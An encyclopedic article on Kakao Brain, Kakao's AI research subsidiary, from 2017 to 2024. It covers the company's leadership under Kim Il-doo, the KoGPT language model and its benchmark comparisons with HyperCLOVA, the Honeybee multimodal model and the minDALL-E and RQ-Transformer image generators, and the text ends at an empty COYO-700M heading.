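# Kakao Brain: Kakao's AI research subsidiary under Kim Il-doo, 2017–2024

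## The company and its chief executives, 2017–2023

Kakao Brain was the artificial intelligence research subsidiary of the South Korean internet company Kakao. It operated as a separate company from February 2017 to October 2024. The engineer Kim Il-doo led it from April 2021 to June 2024, for the last year jointly with a second chief executive. (His name also appears as Kim Il-du and, on research papers, as Ildoo Kim.)

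Kakao runs KakaoTalk, a messenger that serves 49 million people, or 93% of South Korea's population, according to *An efficient path to production AI* (Ryu, Kim and Kilaru, 2025). Kakao also has payment, mobility and entertainment businesses, and it plans to split into two companies on 1 January 2027 to separate the messenger from them, according to *Kakao to spinoff core biz to strengthen AI capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026).

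Most of what Kakao Brain left behind is models, namely the Korean language model KoGPT and several image generators. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A model has open weights if its developer publishes those values for download, though the licence may still restrict their use.

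### Two AI organisations

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. A Kakao company history, *How will the world change with artificial intelligence?*, presents the match as the event that brought AI to public attention. Kakao set up an AI task force in January 2017 and created two separate organisations in February.

Kakao founded Kakao Brain on 1 February 2017 with 20 billion won (about $17.4 million), ETNews reported. Kim Beom-su, Kakao's founder and board chairman, became its chief executive. Kakao also had a separate internal AI team, led by Kim Byung-hak, which drew on the company's search engineers.

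ETNews listed a wide remit for Kakao Brain, covering AI research, business and investment, support for a Korean AI community and a search for talent. A month later, Kakao described a narrower role. According to VentureSquare's *Kakao launches new division to create AI-powered platforms and services*, the subsidiary would mainly do research and share its findings with the public, while the new in-house division would put AI into KakaoTalk, the Daum search portal, taxi-hailing, navigation and payments. A Kakao spokesperson expected "plenty of overlap and cooperation between the two sides".

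The in-house team grew much faster than Kakao Brain. Its first job was a smart speaker, the KakaoMini, and the first 15,000 units sold out in nine minutes that November. By May 2019 the team was part of an internal company of 500 people, which became a separate subsidiary, Kakao Enterprise, on 3 December 2019. Kakao Enterprise sells AI and cloud services to businesses. Kakao Brain stayed small and for its first four years was a research laboratory with little to sell.

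### From the founder to a team leader

Kim Beom-su ran Kakao Brain for about a year and a half. The Asia Business Daily later reported that at the founding he had conceded that the global companies were well ahead but thought their level "not beyond our reach". In September 2018 he handed over to Park Seung-ki, the chief operating officer. According to Brian Impact (2024), the foundation that grew out of Kim Beom-su's donation pledge and that Park later chaired, Park had joined Kakao's predecessor, IWI Lab, in 2007, helped to develop KakaoTalk and later led Kakao's personnel team. He was chief executive of Kakao Brain until March 2021, then stayed on as an adviser and served as interim chief technology officer in 2022.

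On 12 April 2021, Kakao Brain announced Kim Il-doo as its new chief executive. According to Buaeri's *33-Year-Old Young Research Team Leader Appointed as New CEO of Kakao Brain*, Kim was born in 1988 and held engineering degrees from Korea University and Yonsei University. He had joined Kakao as a software engineer in 2012 and had worked since 2018 at Kakao Brain, where he headed the deep learning algorithm research team. In three years he had published more than ten papers at international conferences and won eight awards in machine learning competitions.

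The choice surprised people. In a profile for The Asia Business Daily that December, Kang attributed it to Kim Beom-su and recalled that the industry had doubted whether a team leader in his thirties could run a subsidiary. Neither Kang nor Buaeri quotes Kakao on why it passed over more senior managers, but the most likely reason is that it wanted Kakao Brain to start building large models, and Kim Il-doo could direct that work as an engineer. He had about seven years of experience in AI development, while his two predecessors were the group's founder and a manager who had spent part of his career in personnel. On his appointment, Kim Il-doo said he would use his engineering and research skills to speed up the research and find new business.

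### Kim Il-doo's research

Kang singled out two achievements, and the original papers bear out both in part.

The first concerns data augmentation, which means making extra training images by altering existing ones (flipping them, shifting their colours, cutting out a patch) so that a model learns to ignore such differences. Engineers used to choose the alterations by hand. An earlier method, AutoAugment, automated the choice by trial and error. A controller network proposed a set of alterations, called a policy, and received the accuracy of a model trained with that policy as a reward. Because each proposal required a training run, a search took thousands of hours of processor time.

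Lim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fast AutoAugment*, found a way to skip those runs. Kim and Sungbin Lim, both of Kakao Brain, share first authorship. Their method works like this:

1. Split the training images into two parts, and train a model on the first part only. Do this for five different splits.
2. Freeze each model. Apply candidate policies to the second part of its images, and measure how well the frozen model classifies the altered images.
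3. Use the scores so far to pick the next candidates (a technique called Bayesian optimisation), with 200 candidates in each of two rounds. Keep the ten best from each round.
4. Pool the winners from all the splits, and train the final model once on the whole dataset with them.

The search looks for the policy T that maximises R(θ* | T(D)), where D is the second part of the images, T(D) is those images after alteration, and R is the accuracy of a model with fixed parameters θ*. The idea is that altered images the model still recognises must resemble the data it learned from, so the policy adds variety without making the images unrecognisable. Lim and colleagues call this density matching.

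The savings in search time were large, though they varied a great deal between datasets:

| Image dataset | AutoAugment (GPU hours) | Fast AutoAugment (GPU hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5,000 | 3.5 | about 1,430 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1,000 | 1.5 | about 670 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 15,000 | 450 | about 33 |

Some of the gain comes from hardware, because Lim and colleagues estimated their computing hours on a newer Nvidia chip than the one used for the AutoAugment figures.

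According to Kang, Kim's augmentation research cut "training computation time" by more than 60 times, and he presented it at the NeurIPS conference "last year", which would be 2020. This does not fit *Fast AutoAugment*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2019 and shortens the search for an augmentation policy but not the final training run. None of the paper's comparisons shows a 60-fold reduction. Kim did have an augmentation paper at the 2020 conference, *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020), which describes a way to select alterations for each image when it is classified. Kang may have confused the two papers. The 60-fold figure is best left out of any account of Kim's work.

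The new method was roughly as accurate as the old one. With the larger of two networks on ImageNet, Lim and colleagues got an error rate of 19.4%, compared with AutoAugment's 20.0%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset similar to CIFAR-10, their method was slightly worse with most networks. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper for the method's speed. But their summary, on NeurIPS's page for *Fast AutoAugment* (2019), notes that neither method strongly outperformed a random choice from the same carefully designed set of alterations, and they asked for a more thorough comparison with random search. The paper made a real advance in efficiency, though the search itself may not have improved accuracy much.

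The second achievement was a win in the Lung Nodule Database (LNDb) challenge, which ran from November 2019 to February 2020. The main task was to recommend, from a chest CT scan, how soon a patient should come back, using four classes that follow medical guidelines on lung nodules. Kang described the challenge a little differently, as a contest in early lung cancer diagnosis. *LNDb Challenge on automatic lung cancer patient management* (Pedrosa, Aresta et al., 2020) describes the entries. Kim, who entered alone, tuned nnU-Net, an existing network for medical images, to find the nodules and judge their texture, and then applied the guidelines as fixed rules.

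He scored 0.580 on the final test, on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The only other entrant in the main task at that stage scored 0.464. The gap was not statistically significant on the small test set, although it had been in the earlier validation round. His score is perhaps more impressive when compared with that of the radiologists, whose own agreement with the reference answers averaged 0.604.

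His record is that of a capable research engineer who was good at getting known methods to work and making them more efficient. This was useful preparation for building large models on a limited budget, but it was little evidence of whether he could run a business.

### "Season 2"

Kim called 2021 "Kakao Brain Season 2". According to Buaeri, his goals at his appointment were to do more research on core technologies, such as AI with high cognitive abilities, and to develop services with a significant social impact. He wanted the company to work with a startup mindset.

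Kakao Brain had about 60 staff in December 2021, according to Kang, roughly an eighth of the number in Kakao's in-house AI unit when it was reorganised in 2019. In November 2021 the company adopted Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, with a capacity of more than 1 exaFLOPS, or 10^18 operations a second. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain Introduces One of Korea's Largest Supercomputers* ranked the system among the country's largest for deep learning. Kakao Brain used it as a service on Google Cloud, so it did not need to build a data centre. By December 2022 it was also using Google Cloud to train its image model, Karlo, as Lee reported in *Google Cloud and Kakao Brain Enhance 'Kallo' Machine Learning Training*.

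The company needed that capacity to catch up with its domestic rival Naver, which had unveiled a Korean model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021. KoGPT had 6 billion, and Maeil Business Newspaper's *Kakao Brain to introduce Google's TPU to upgrade its hyperscale AI model* reported that the company aimed to enlarge KoGPT's capacity 100 times. Its parent company, Kakao, increased spending on research and development, of which AI was only a part, from 535.4 billion won in 2020 to 1.02 trillion in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily.

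Kim gave his fullest account of the programme at a press conference on 20 December 2021. He said Kakao Brain had assembled 2 billion pairs of images and text, compared with 1.8 billion at Google and 1 billion at OpenAI. In January 2022 it would release part of a model that understood both images and text, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year to Unveil the World's Largest Multimodal AI*. He also promised to publish the dataset, although elsewhere the same article describes him as only "considering" a partial release. The dataset Kakao Brain eventually published, COYO-700M, has about 747 million pairs.

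He also named healthcare and education as fields for applications because he considered both "high value-added sectors". Kang reported that in healthcare, Kakao Brain was developing a system to predict protein structures and had invested 5 billion won in a company that designs drugs with AI. In education, it was still considering tools for learning languages and programming.

Kakao Brain's plan for earning income from its research was less clear. Kim told Aju Daily in February 2022 that he saw two "axes": a platform offering models of commercial quality, and services that Kakao Brain would build itself for end users. He expected an app related to English in the first half of that year, and said such services did not need a very large model. This was a lot of work for about 60 people who were also doing research.

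OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Kim presented his next public programme on 2 March 2023, in a 90-minute online briefing. He now described Kakao Brain as an "ultra-large generative AI company", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain "Focusing on Image Generation AI Models and AI Healthcare"*, and gave it three tasks for the year: new products based on Karlo, including a scheme to support startups that used it; AI diagnostic services; and language model and chatbot technology. The chief technology officer, Kim Kwang-seop, promised a new KoGPT by the end of June. The healthcare team wanted to demonstrate software that drafts reports on chest X-rays, and the drug discovery team hoped to shorten a search of five to ten years to two or three. Neither that article nor Baek's Korea Times report on the briefing mentions education.

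### The second chief executive

Shareholders appointed Kim Byung-hak co-chief executive alongside Kim Il-doo at an extraordinary meeting on 9 June 2023. Kim Byung-hak had led Kakao's in-house AI team from February 2017, moved with that team's work to Kakao Enterprise, and left in May 2021. He had been running a new AI task force at Kakao since April 2023.

The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain Transitions to Co-CEO System to Strengthen AI Capabilities* reports that Kim Il-doo kept advanced research and building large models, while Kim Byung-hak took on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) and the search for "vertical" services, or products for one specific use. Each would manage his business and strategy independently, and the two would coordinate on the company's overall plan.

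Kakao said it made the change to gather the group's AI capabilities inside Kakao Brain, because the field was changing fast, and to pair the researcher with someone experienced in building successful business models. Baek's *Kakao's AI arm appoints new CEO* quotes Kim Byung-hak as hoping for "a new business model that has never existed before".

The second reason probably mattered more. In March 2023 Kakao's chief executive, Hong Eun-taek, had told shareholders that the group would focus on "sharp vertical AI services" and on cost, and would release such services within the year. Kim Byung-hak took on that half of the job. It had been one of Kim Il-doo's two priorities in 2022, so the appointment narrowed his role even though he kept his title. The joint arrangement lasted a year, until Kim Il-doo left the company on 19 June 2024, as The Asia Business Daily reported two days later.

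## KoGPT, the Korean language model

Kakao Brain released KoGPT on 16 November 2021, seven months after Kim Il-doo became chief executive. It was a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, and anyone could download it from GitHub. Kim is listed first among the four developers in the model's official citation, which suggests he was still doing engineering work while running the company.

### Why Korean needed its own model

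GPT-3 was trained on very little Korean. Naver's researchers put Korean at under 0.02% of the characters in its training text, and English at 92.7%, in the paper describing their own Korean model, HyperCLOVA (Kim, Kim et al., 2021, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*).

GPT-3's way of dividing text into tokens was a further handicap. It starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merges those that often occur together. An English letter takes up one byte and a Korean character three, so Korean text tends to break into more tokens. It therefore takes more computation to process and uses up more of the limited amount of text the model can read at once.

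Korean attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, so the way a model divides text can affect its performance. Kim and colleagues trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that divided text differently. The version that first separated words into their grammatical parts scored 58.7 on a test of sorting news headlines by topic, while the one that used plain byte merging scored 48.3.

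Kim Il-doo also favored releasing the model openly because, as he argued in Kang's *Kakao Brain Unveils Korean Super Large AI Language Model 'KoGPT'* (2021), such models require so much money and computing power that universities and startups need access to models built by others. He told Aju Daily that he also wanted to combine the technology with a virtual human figure to make a "digital human" for Kakao's users. Versions in English, Japanese, Vietnamese and Malaysian were to follow.

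### Design and size

KoGPT is a transformer, the same type of neural network as GPT-3. *KakaoBrain project KoGPT*, the model card (technical documentation) that accompanies the download, gives its dimensions. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes these lists through 28 layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token draw information from the tokens before it, then a feed-forward step expands each token's list to 16,384 numbers and shrinks it back to 4,096. The model then gives a probability for each of the 64,512 tokens in its vocabulary. It can read 2,048 tokens at a time. According to Kang, the training data contained 200 billion tokens of Korean.

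These dimensions account for nearly all of the model's parameters. The attention step needs four grids of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, and the feed-forward step needs two of 4,096 × 16,384:

28 × (4 × 4,096² + 2 × 4,096 × 16,384) ≈ 5.64 billion

Two vocabulary tables, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them, add 2 × 64,512 × 4,096 ≈ 0.53 billion parameters. The total is about 6.17 billion, just under a million below the published figure of 6,166,502,400 because this calculation omits some small terms.

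At two bytes per parameter, KoGPT takes up about 12.3 GB, so Kakao Brain recommends a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The more precise four-byte version needs a 32 GB card. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take up 350 GB even at two bytes each. A university laboratory could run KoGPT on a single card, which was probably its main practical attraction.

### The comparison with HyperCLOVA

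A model like KoGPT learns only to predict the next token, but users can get it to do other tasks through few-shot prompting. To classify a film review, for example, a user would:

1. Write out some other reviews, each followed by the correct label, "positive" or "negative".
2. Add the new review without a label.
3. Let the model continue the text. The most likely continuation is another label, and the user takes that as the answer.

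The model's parameters stay the same throughout. Fine-tuning does change them, and usually needs thousands of labelled examples for each task.

Kakao Brain tested KoGPT in this way on three Korean datasets and compared its scores with those Naver had published for HyperCLOVA. NSMC consists of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and YNAT consists of Yonhap news agency headlines to sort into seven topics. In KLUE-STS, the model judges whether two sentences mean roughly the same thing. The NSMC score is the percentage of correct answers. The other two scores use F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The last row shows the baseline Kim and colleagues used, which consists of smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned for each task.

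| Model | Parameters | NSMC | YNAT | KLUE-STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoGPT | 6 billion | 87.8 | 78.0 | 64.3 |
| HyperCLOVA | 6.9 billion | 83.8 | 67.5 | 59.3 |
| HyperCLOVA | 13 billion | 87.9 | 67.9 | 60.0 |
| HyperCLOVA | 39 billion | 88.0 | 71.4 | 61.6 |
| HyperCLOVA | 82 billion | 88.2 | 72.7 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT models | under 1 billion | 89.7 | 82.6 | 75.9 |

On these figures, KoGPT nearly matched a model 13 times its size on two tests and beat it by more than five points on the third. This would have been an excellent result in 2021, but it is unclear whether the comparison was fair. Kim and colleagues put 70 examples in each prompt for NSMC and YNAT and 40 for KLUE-STS, and averaged results over several random sets of examples. Kakao Brain does not state in the model card how many examples it used, how it worded the prompts or whether it averaged several runs.

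Those details can change the result. HyperCLOVA's 6.9-billion-parameter version averaged 83.8 on NSMC over 12 sets of examples, but reached 87.6 with its best set. If Kakao Brain picked a good prompt for KoGPT, that choice could account for most of KoGPT's lead over the Naver model closest in size. The 0.4-point gap between KoGPT and the largest HyperCLOVA means little, since the larger model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.75 points across sets.

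Training data may also explain some of KoGPT's lead. Naver trained the HyperCLOVA versions in the table on 150 billion of the 562 billion tokens it had collected, while KoGPT was reportedly trained on 200 billion. The two companies divided text into tokens differently, so the counts are not strictly comparable. In Naver's experiments, YNAT, where KoGPT did best, was the test most sensitive to how text was divided, so KoGPT's vocabulary may have helped. KLUE-STS is the least informative of the three tests, because HyperCLOVA's score barely changed between 137 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

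Kakao Brain originally published a second table, which covered fine-tuning and p-tuning, a method that leaves the model unchanged and trains only a few artificial tokens in its input. The company deleted the table after someone reported problems with it on GitHub (issue 17). In the model card, Kakao Brain explains that the comparison was hard to regard as fair because the table compared different algorithms and the company could not confirm how the performance had been measured.

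The few-shot table is still available, but its method is also undocumented. KoGPT was probably a strong Korean model for its size when it was released, but there is too little evidence to show that it equalled the 82-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA.

### Data, licence and uses

Kakao Brain trained KoGPT on a collection it called the "ryan dataset", without filtering out profanity, sexual material or political content. The company warns that the model can therefore produce socially unacceptable text without notice, and that it does worse on dialects and on languages other than Korean. Naver had been more careful, discarding documents with too much swearing and masking personal details such as telephone and bank account numbers.

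KoGPT's code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but its trained parameters are under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the distribution of modified versions. A startup could experiment with KoGPT but could not sell a product that ran on the downloaded model or publish a fine-tuned version. Kim's talk of open access for startups had implied much more freedom than this.

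On 12 October 2022, Kakao (2022) announced a public API that gave developers another way to use KoGPT. Their programs could send text to the model and receive a continuation. Kakao suggested using it to summarise text, answer questions, translate and detect sentiment.

Running such a service was expensive. According to NVIDIA, KoGPT generated text so slowly that Kakao Brain would have needed many more servers, and the team's own attempts to speed it up achieved little. Kakao Brain then adopted FasterTransformer, an NVIDIA program that merges processing steps and stores intermediate results so that the model does not recompute them for every new token. NVIDIA reports a speed-up of as much as 400% on one graphics card and more than 1,100% on four, with a saving of just over 15% in total cost.

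The best-known use of KoGPT was a book of poems, *The Reason for Writing Poems*. Kakao Brain and the media art group Slitscope trained a version of the model, called Sia, on existing poetry, and it then wrote poems from keywords and instructions. The book has 53 poems and was due out on 8 August 2022. Lee's *Kakao Brain Publishes Poetry Collection Using Ultra-Large AI Language Model 'KoGPT'* gives the number of training poems as more than 13,000, but Kakao's *Imagine and Command* (2023) gives it as just over 3,000. Kakao also says the output went through "meticulous refinement" before publication, so the book is weak evidence of what the model could write unaided.

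On 19 March 2023 Kakao Brain opened a trial of Dadaum, a chatbot for the general public that combined KoGPT with the image model Karlo inside KakaoTalk. The company had planned for a small group, but more than 12,000 people used the service within a day and it stopped working properly. Kakao Brain suspended it the next afternoon and aimed to bring it back in April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's ChatGPT 'Dadaeum' Returns in April to Enhance Completeness*. A rival chatbot on KakaoTalk, from the startup Upstage, already had more than 460,000 users.

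### KoGPT 2.0

Kakao Brain had promised a new KoGPT for the first half of 2023. Baek's *Kakao to release generative AI models* (2023) reports that it was to be "based on GPT-3.5", the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. Kakao Brain could not have built its own model directly on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had not released the parameters. It presumably meant that it would train the new KoGPT to follow instructions and hold a conversation, as OpenAI had done with its model.

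On 4 May, Kakao's chief executive, Hong Eun-taek, told investors that the release of KoGPT 2.0 was postponed to the second half of the year. Kakao Brain would use the extra months for testing and for training on more advanced Korean. Hong thought the model would be competitive as a Korean chat interface, but KED Global's *Kakao to unveil upgraded Korean language chatbot KoGPT in H2* (2023) said it appeared to lag behind ChatGPT "by all standards". KED Global also reports that Kakao expected a possible operating loss of about 300 billion won that year from its new businesses in AI, cloud computing and healthcare, while The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao "KoGPT to be released in the second half"* reports the figure as expected spending.

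On 3 August Hong promised no further delay. Park's *Kakao speeds up launch of hyperscale AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that the model would come out "after October" unless something uncontrollable happened. Other reports of the same call differ on the date. KED Global's *Kakao to release super-large AI model, superapp* (2023) gives "as soon as October", and Daum's *Kakao's operating profit drops, but quarterly revenue rises* (2023) gives October "at the latest".

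Hong also said that Kakao was testing models with 6, 13, 25 and 65 billion parameters. He said the winner would be the company with a cost-effective model suited to its services, regardless of who first built a very large one. The 6-billion-parameter model had proved the most cost-effective for summarising KakaoTalk messages, according to Daum's *Kakao plans new cost-efficient AI* (2023). These plans were a clear retreat from 2021, when Kim Il-doo had talked of making KoGPT 100 times larger. The largest model under test was about ten times the size of the original KoGPT, and the 6-billion-parameter model was no larger than the original.

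Money was part of the reason, as Kakao's operating profit had fallen 34% from a year earlier, to 113.5 billion won, and Kakao Brain's losses were growing as it hired staff and paid for computing. Bae Jae-hyun, Kakao's chief investment officer, expected AI spending to peak in the second half of 2023 and then fall sharply. To save money, Kakao Brain was training its AI models on the cloud service of its sister company, Kakao Enterprise. Kakao planned to use KoGPT 2.0 first in business messaging, for bookings, orders and customer enquiries.

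Kakao Brain did not release the model in October. On 9 November Hong said that the company had finished some of the models and was fine-tuning open-source models from elsewhere. Daum's *Kakao CEO apologizes for SM stock manipulation allegations* (2023) presents his remarks as an answer to speculation that Kakao's legal troubles would delay KoGPT. Prosecutors were investigating Kakao's purchase of the music company SM Entertainment, and Bae was under arrest, though he denied wrongdoing. KED Global's *Kakao bets on AI bot for breakthrough* (2023) reports that Hong expected a model built on open-source work to cut the cost of generative AI.

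The model was still in internal testing on 15 February 2024, more than seven months after the original deadline. Hong told investors it was good enough to use in Kakao's services and that Kakao would follow a "hybrid strategy" of combining its own models with global ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao "LLM KoGPT 2.0, Advanced Through Internal Testing"*.

Kakao gave no single reason for the delays. The legal troubles may have contributed, but they cannot explain the first postponement, which came months before the arrest. A more likely cause is that Kakao had less reason to finish KoGPT 2.0 as the work went on. In July 2023 Meta released open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, close to three of the four sizes Kakao was testing. Kakao could now adapt a free model to Korean instead of paying to train its own from scratch, and Hong's remarks in November and February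 suggest it was moving that way.

### Honeybee

In December 2023, four Kakao Brain researchers published Honeybee, a multimodal language model that answers questions about images as well as text. It is built on Vicuna, an open-source chatbot model, rather than KoGPT.

*Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the projector, the component that connects an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns a picture into a grid of features, one for each region, and the projector converts these into visual tokens that the language model can read alongside the words of a question. The language model does most of the computing, so the number of visual tokens largely determines how fast the whole system runs.

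Existing projectors had opposite weaknesses. A linear projector turns each feature into one token, which preserves detail but produces many tokens. A resampler condenses the picture into any chosen number of tokens but tends to concentrate on a few prominent regions. In one example, it focused on a man and missed the food, the cups and the people behind him.

Honeybee's main projector, the C-Abstractor, condenses the picture while keeping track of where things are. It uses convolution, an operation that combines each region with its neighbours, then averages nearby regions to reach the desired number of tokens, and then applies convolution again. Cha and colleagues compared the projectors on six tests of spatial understanding, such as locating an object:

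| Projector | Visual tokens | Seconds per training step | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampler | 144 | 2.28 | 43.9 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 2.23 | 53.5 |
| Resampler | 256 | 3.12 | 45.6 |
| Linear | 256 | 3.04 | 52.6 |
| C-Abstractor | 256 | 3.07 | 56.3 |

The C-Abstractor with 144 tokens slightly outscored the linear projector with 256, and each of its training steps took about a quarter less time. This is the paper's most convincing result because it isolates the effect of the projector.

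Honeybee also beat the best earlier models that Cha and colleagues compared it with. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of image understanding, its largest version scored 73.6 against a previous best of 67.7. On SEED-Bench, a similar test, it scored 68.6 against 68.1. That version used 576 visual tokens, so it lost much of the efficiency that the new projector made possible.

Training data also had a large effect on these scores. When the researchers removed about 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the second stage of training, a smaller version's MMBench score fell from 69.2 to 30.4. Much of a high score on such a test therefore depended on practice with its format, and the projector cannot account for all of Honeybee's lead over earlier models.

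## The image models and the COYO dataset

Kakao Brain released three models that generate images from text: minDALL-E in December 2021, RQ-Transformer in March 2022 and Karlo in December 2022. minDALL-E and Karlo used designs that OpenAI had already published, while RQ-Transformer came from Kakao Brain's own research with POSTECH, a South Korean university. Kim Il-doo is not credited as an author on any of them, although his name comes first in KoGPT's citation. The researcher Saehoon Kim worked on all three models and on COYO-700M, the dataset of web images that Kakao Brain published in August 2022.

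### minDALL-E

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E in January 2021 but did not release the full model. Kakao Brain offered minDALL-E as a smaller version open to everyone, according to Buaeri's *Kakao AI Unveils Massive Model That Writes and Draws*. minDALL-E had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with DALL-E's 12 billion, and Kakao Brain trained it on 14 million image-text pairs from two public datasets, CC3M and CC12M.

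Like a language model, minDALL-E predicts the next item in a sequence, but the items it produces are pieces of a picture. Kakao Brain's *minDALL-E on Conceptual Captions*, the documentation for the download, describes two networks and a final selection:

1. An existing network called VQGAN divides a 256 × 256-pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid and replaces each cell with the closest entry in a fixed list of 16,384 codes. This replacement is called quantization. The image is now a sequence of 256 codes.
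2. A transformer learns to predict those codes one at a time, from the caption and the codes that came before.
3. For a new caption, the transformer generates 256 codes and VQGAN converts them into pixels.
4. The system repeats this to get many candidate pictures, and CLIP ranks them.

CLIP is an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture fits a text. It converts each into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for matching pairs closer together. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs and DALL-E on 250 million, according to a talk on image-text datasets by Kakao Brain engineer Byeon (2022), *초거대모델 학습을 위한 이미지-텍스트 데이터셋*.

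The main change from DALL-E was VQGAN, which Kakao Brain took from other researchers and fine-tuned slightly. It produces sharper pictures than OpenAI's equivalent and uses a quarter as many codes as DALL-E's 32 × 32 grid.

Most of the scores for these models are Fréchet Inception Distances (FID), which compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts every image into a list of numbers. The FID is then calculated from the mean μ and the covariance Σ (how the numbers vary together) of the generated set, g, and the real set, r:

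FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½)

Identical statistics give 0, so lower is better. FID takes no account of whether each picture matches its caption.

Kakao Brain reported an FID of 14.7 for minDALL-E and 27.5 for DALL-E, using 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. Kakao Brain used CLIP to choose the best of 32 pictures for each caption, so the 14.7 does not describe minDALL-E's typical output. OpenAI had also used CLIP to choose among DALL-E's samples, so the selection alone does not make the comparison unfair. The score depends heavily on the set-up. Lee and colleagues list minDALL-E at 24.6 in a later table that follows a different test procedure, DALL-Eval.

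The comparison shows that a fairly small model trained on public data could produce pictures that looked realistic overall, but it is not evidence that minDALL-E was better than DALL-E at drawing what the user asked for. It probably was not, since it had less than a tenth of the training data.

Adapting the model also took little compute. Kakao Brain fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, in about 36 hours on eight graphics cards. The fine-tuned model scored 15.55, about the same as a VQGAN-based model of similar size (15.78).

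### RQ-Transformer

The computation in a transformer's attention step grows with the square of the sequence length, so the model takes much less computing power to run on a shorter sequence of codes. A coarser grid shortens the sequence, but each code must then describe a larger patch of the picture.

A grid of H × W codes, each chosen from a list of K entries, holds HW log₂ K bits. minDALL-E uses 256 codes from a list of 16,384 entries, so its grid holds 256 × 14 = 3,584 bits. An 8 × 8 grid would need a list of 16,384⁴ entries, or about 7 × 10^16, to hold as much, which is far too many to train.

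Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Image Generation using Residual Quantization*, kept the list at 16,384 entries and used it four times for each cell. The method approximates a value, then approximates the remaining error, and so on. Suppose the list is −6, −2, −0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 6, and the value to store is 7.43:

| Step | To approximate | Closest entry | Total so far | Remaining error |
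|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 6 | 6 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 2 | 8 | −0.57 |
| 3 | −0.57 | −0.5 | 7.5 | −0.07 |
| 4 | −0.07 | −0.1 | 7.4 | 0.03 |

The error is 1.43 after one code and 0.03 after four. The real model uses the same procedure, but each cell and each entry e(k) is a list of 256 numbers. It starts with the cell's original numbers, r₀ = z. At step d, it picks the code k_d that minimises ‖r_{d−1} − e(k)‖² and passes the error r_d = r_{d−1} − e(k_d) to the next step. The sum of the chosen entries approximates z.

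To test the method by itself, Lee and colleagues stored ImageNet pictures as codes, restored them and measured the FID between the originals and the copies:

| Grid | Codes per cell | Entries in the list | FID of restored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 16,384 | 4.90 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 | 16,384 | 17.95 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 | 131,072 | 17.09 |
| 8 × 8 | 2 | 16,384 | 10.77 |
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 16,384 | 4.73 |

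Making the list eight times longer barely helped, but using four codes per cell recovered all the quality lost by moving to the coarser grid. This is strong evidence for the method because little else differs between the rows.

Four codes in each of 64 cells still make 256 codes, so placing them in one long sequence would not reduce the computation. RQ-Transformer instead uses a large "spatial" transformer to process the 64 cells, with the four codes of each added together, and a small "depth" transformer to predict the four codes within each cell. For the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the paper's complexity formula implies that attention takes about one-eighteenth of the computation that one long sequence would need. The measured gain was smaller, with RQ-Transformer generating images 4.1 to 5.6 times faster than a VQGAN-based model of the same size at equal batch sizes.

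RQ-Transformer also produced better images than the VQGAN-based model. On ImageNet, the version with 1.4 billion parameters scored 11.56, or 8.71 with a longer-trained quantizer, against 15.78 for the VQGAN-based model. The largest version, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 7.55. When a classifier kept only the best eighth of its pictures, the score fell to 3.80, which beat the 4.59 of ADM, a leading model of a different type. Without that selection, RQ-Transformer did worse than BigGAN-deep, a much smaller and older model that scored 6.84.

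To generate images from captions, Lee and colleagues trained a 654-million-parameter version of their model on CC3M. Its FID score, where lower is better, was 12.33, compared with 22.61 for ImageBART, a model more than four times its size. They acknowledged that they had not scaled up their text-to-image model, and that their models performed worse than StyleGAN2, an established image generator, on small datasets.

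Engineers had already used residual quantization for speech in the early 1980s. The paper made it work for image generation, with one list shared by all four steps and a transformer designed around the stacked codes. Of Kakao Brain's image models, this one has the best claim to originality.

After submitting the paper, the researchers trained the version that Kakao Brain promoted to the public, which does not appear in the paper. It has 3.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 30 million pairs from CC3M, CC12M and part of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. It scored 16.9 on MS-COCO, compared with 24.6 for minDALL-E in the same table. Lee and colleagues published its parameters but withheld the training code to prevent misuse, and they banned commercial use.

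In its press release, Kakao Brain (2022) said the model was twice as fast as minDALL-E and faster than "every other text-to-image generator available worldwide". Later in the release, the company called it only the fastest of its own models. The paper's speed test covers just one outside design, so the worldwide claim has little support.

### COYO-700M

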